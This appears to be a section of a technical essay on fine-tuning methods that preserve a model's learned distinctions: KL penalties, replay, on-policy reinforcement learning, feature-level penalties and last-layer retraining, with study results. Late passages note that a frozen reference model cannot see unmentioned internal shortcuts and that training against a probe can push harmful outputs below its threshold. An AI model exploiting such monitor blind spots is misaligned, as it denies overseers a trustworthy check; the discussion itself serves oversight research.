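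Benchmarks on which classifiers do badly on known groups give some evidence about such remedies. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) compares several methods for detecting blond hair, a task where ordinary training does badly on blond men. Group DRO uses group labels to give more weight to whichever group the classifier handles worst. It raised accuracy on the worst group from 46.9% to 88.9% and lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 92.9%. A contrastive method that infers the groups from a first model's errors reached 88.8% on the worst group, with an average of 89.9%. The gains may come more from how the classifier uses its features than from the features themselves, since Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work in which ordinary training learned features about as good as those from Group DRO.

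### When nobody knows which distinction matters

Developers can protect unknown distinctions by holding the whole model near its starting point. In reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities π have moved from the original ones π₀:

objective = average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

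The sum runs over all possible answers y. If the original model gave a true answer 75% of the time and a false one 25%, and training makes the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.14.

The setting β determines how much the penalty restrains the model. In the idealised version of this training, each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β). With rewards of 0 and 1 and a β of 0.05, a value used in published experiments, the probability of a rewarded answer relative to an unrewarded one rises by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million. A penalty this weak does little to protect answers that earn lower rewards.

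The penalty also compares only outputs, so it can't detect a distinction shrinking in the representation while the readout compensates. And it normally compares them only on prompts from the new task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that this is the wrong place to look. They prove a limit on how much performance an old task can lose:

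loss of performance ≤ B√(HD/2)

Here B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task's prompts. With a reward between 0 and 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and a D of 0.0001, the reward on the old task can fall by at most 0.1. A small divergence on the new task's prompts does not guarantee this unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

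Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five reasoning tasks in a row. With a common reinforcement learning method, a 4-billion-weight model averaged 59.3% accuracy immediately after learning each task but 48.5% at the end of the sequence. Adding a KL penalty changed these figures to 58.7% and 52.2%. Across the three model sizes, the penalty's effect on final accuracy was inconsistent, and it reduced learning in all of them.

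Replay mixes examples from earlier training into the new data, so that differences that mattered for the old tasks affect the loss again. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on eight varied tasks in sequence. Without protection against forgetting, its average final score was 0.379. Replaying 2% of each earlier task's data raised that to 0.534, and replaying 10% raised it only slightly further, to 0.542. But replay protects only the distinctions that the old examples test, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not have them.

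### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning can limit drift even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions, some with SFT and others with reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Among versions that had learned the new task about equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their ability on unrelated tests. The SFT versions lost much more, especially after training on mathematics.

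Shenfeld and colleagues' proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it currently writes. They illustrate it with a small network that labels pictures of digits, where any even digit counts as correct for a picture of an even number. Suppose that the network, shown a 4, gives "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 19%, "2" 1% and the odd digits 20% in total. Reinforcement learning rewards all even answers equally, so ideally it removes the odd ones and leaves the others in proportion. The divergence from the original network is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on labels that are always "2" ends with a divergence of −ln 0.01, or 4.6. Both networks get every such picture right, but the second has changed far more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, on-policy training converges on the successful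 solution with the smallest divergence from the original model.

They also tested whether this closeness accounts for the forgetting. The divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. When they used SFT with the correct labels closest to the original outputs, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Changes in the small network's hidden activity explained only 52% to 55% of the variation, so a large shift in a representation is an unreliable sign that a model has lost an ability.

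*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. SFT on an arithmetic puzzle raised Llama 3.1 8B's puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on other tests, including two safety tests, by an average of 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tests. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, which supports the on-policy explanation. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote a fresh set of training answers before each pass through the data. However, the divergence did not always predict forgetting in these experiments.

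Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT but does not eliminate it. In Luo and colleagues' sequence of five tasks, reinforcement learning without a penalty lost 10.9 points and SFT lost 22.5. The two earlier teams trained on one task at a time, whereas Luo and colleagues used several tasks unfamiliar to the model, which may explain why they saw more forgetting. All three teams measured test scores and did not probe for neglected distinctions. On-policy training also does not protect against a reward that favours wrong answers. If convincing falsehoods receive more reward than the truth, the high-reward model closest to the original will still be misleading.

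### Protecting interpretable features

Another approach is to protect features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the original model. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues tried this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026). They built a dictionary of 2,048 features from the original image network, with 16 active for each image. After standard fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, the features active before and after overlapped by only 19%. They describe this as erasing about 80% of the model's concepts.

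Standard fine-tuning clearly reorganised the representation and did some damage, but the old dictionary can't show which concepts are gone because it fitted the new activity too badly. Its squared error was 1.28 times the activity's total variance, worse than always predicting the average. A comparable fine-tuned model from an earlier study still averaged 83.1% on four other image datasets without further training on them, compared with 86.7% for the original.

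Their remedy adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

loss = cross-entropy + a‖Δr − WΔs‖² + b · (average activity of newly active features)

Here Δr is the change in an image's representation, Δs is the change in its features, and W converts features back into a representation. The first penalty discourages changes that the dictionary can't describe. The second discourages activating features that were inactive for that image in the original model. Since 16 features must always be active, a model that activates no new ones must keep the original 16 and can only change their strengths.

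With these penalties, feature overlap rose to 78%. Accuracy on ImageNet was 82.9%, compared with 81.3% after standard fine-tuning, and average accuracy on four altered or harder versions of the dataset rose from 59.1% to 64.6%. The penalties therefore did not reduce accuracy here, but when Morelli and colleagues raised their overall strength from 50 to 90, ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 83.2% to 82.5%, while the average on the other versions rose from 64.3% to 64.7%.

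Most of this benefit doesn't depend on interpretable features. A plain penalty on the squared change in the representation, ‖Δr‖², gave 82.8% and 64.5%. The feature method was also sensitive to the dictionary. Accuracy on one of the harder versions fell from 52.6% to 46.3% when the dictionary had 32 active features instead of 16 and nothing else was adjusted.

Ning and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models. They measure each feature's drift, dᵢ, as the average size of its change on a set of texts, and add two penalties to the loss:

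protect: pᵢ · max(0, dᵢ − allowance)²

guide: max(0, mᵢ · minimum − dᵢ)²

The score mᵢ is near 1 for features the new task uses and near 0 for others. In the version that stores no old data, pᵢ is 1 − mᵢ, so the features the task uses must move and the others must stay nearly still. A second version stores 200 texts from each earlier task and is designed to keep every feature steady on them. The table gives Gemma's average scores on the eight tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an older method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

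| Method | Right after learning each task | After all eight tasks | Share of each score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.564 | 0.379 | 0.693 |
| EWC | 0.584 | 0.524 | 0.896 |
| Replay of 10% | 0.576 | 0.542 | 0.932 |
| Features, no stored data | 0.580 | 0.539 | 0.932 |
| Features, with stored texts | 0.570 | 0.559 | 0.970 |
| Separate added weights for each task | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.965 |

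Protecting features works, but its lead over EWC without stored data is within the variation between runs. Adding separate weights for each task did better on this sequence of tasks, but on a second sequence of ten biomedical tasks, protecting features with stored texts led by a wide margin.

Ning and colleagues argue that it is better to protect features than weights, because each weight serves many purposes. By their measure, protecting the neurons important to one task constrained the features of another task 91% to 96% as much as those of the first. Protecting features instead reduced this to between 43% and 61%.

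For overseers, the version without stored data has a serious weakness, because it may not protect the distinctions that the new task puts at risk. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse requests that contain alarming words, whether or not they are harmful. Features that separate real harm from harmless wording are likely to be active on those requests, so the method would treat them as part of the task and let them change. The method best protects distinctions that have little to do with the new task, and brief fine-tuning hardly threatens those. Neither version can directly protect a distinction that the dictionary lacks.

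### When the distinction is only unused

If the representation still contains a distinction, developers can keep the representation unchanged and train a new readout. Kirichenko and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of land and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, 95% of each type of bird appeared on the matching background. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a classifier trained without any mismatched backgrounds improved from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had kept the features needed to recognise the birds but relied too heavily on the background.

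The researchers then discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, then average accuracy, both in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| Blond hair | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
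| Logical relations between sentences | 65.9 / 82.8 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

Retraining only the last layer did about as well as training the whole network with group labels. But it can't recover information the representation lacks. In images that combined a simple digit with a photo of a car or truck, a retrained last layer could not reliably identify the vehicle if the digit had predicted the label perfectly in training. Retraining the last layer also doesn't always reverse a strong reliance on one cue. An ImageNet classifier classified images with conflicting cues by shape only 21% of the time and otherwise by texture. Retraining its last layer on images with the texture removed raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those images reached 81%.

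Later tests narrow the claim. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* varied the balance of groups in both stages of training and found that a new last layer helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Developers therefore need to know the groups or have a stand-in, such as the examples the first model gets wrong. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains vulnerable to misleading cues.

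Developers can also keep a copy of the model from before fine-tuning and have it judge, for example, whether a request is harmful or a claim is true, while the fine-tuned model writes the answer. Of the remedies here, only this one would still work after fine-tuning had erased a distinction, because the copy's weights never changed. But it requires running a second model, and the copy can read only the text that the fine-tuned model receives and produces. If the fine-tuned model takes a shortcut without mentioning it, the copy can't read the internal activity that might reveal the shortcut. The copy also lacks whatever the fine-tuned model has learned since, so it may misjudge work that is too difficult for it.

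Averaging the two models' weights avoids running both. In the CLIP study, averaging raised feature overlap from 19% to 43%, but the averaged model is a compromise between the two, so it doesn't provide an independent check.

### The price of keeping everything

Some compression is part of learning a task well. Flesch and colleagues' networks handled noise better when they discarded the irrelevant position, and a model that must stay close to a poor starting point can't learn much. The original CLIP model scored only 8.7 out of 100 on identifying animals in photos from automatic wildlife cameras. Standard fine-tuning raised the score to 47.2, but averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally raised it only to 38.6.

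Strong protection against forgetting can stop learning almost completely. When Ning and colleagues made the EWC penalty 100 times stronger, Gemma retained 99% of what it learned, but its average score right after each task fell from 0.584 to 0.412. Without protection, it reached 0.564. A developer who compared the models only by the share retained would therefore have chosen the worse one.

A measure can also stop tracking a distinction once a model is trained on it. The plain penalty in the CLIP study kept CKA, the measure of overall similarity, at 1.00, yet feature overlap was only 67%. The feature method's figure of 78% has a similar weakness, because the method's loss directly rewards the model for keeping the same features active. Training against a fixed probe can also shift harmful outputs below the probe's threshold without removing the distinction. Developers who train on such a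 measure therefore need a second test that the training never uses.
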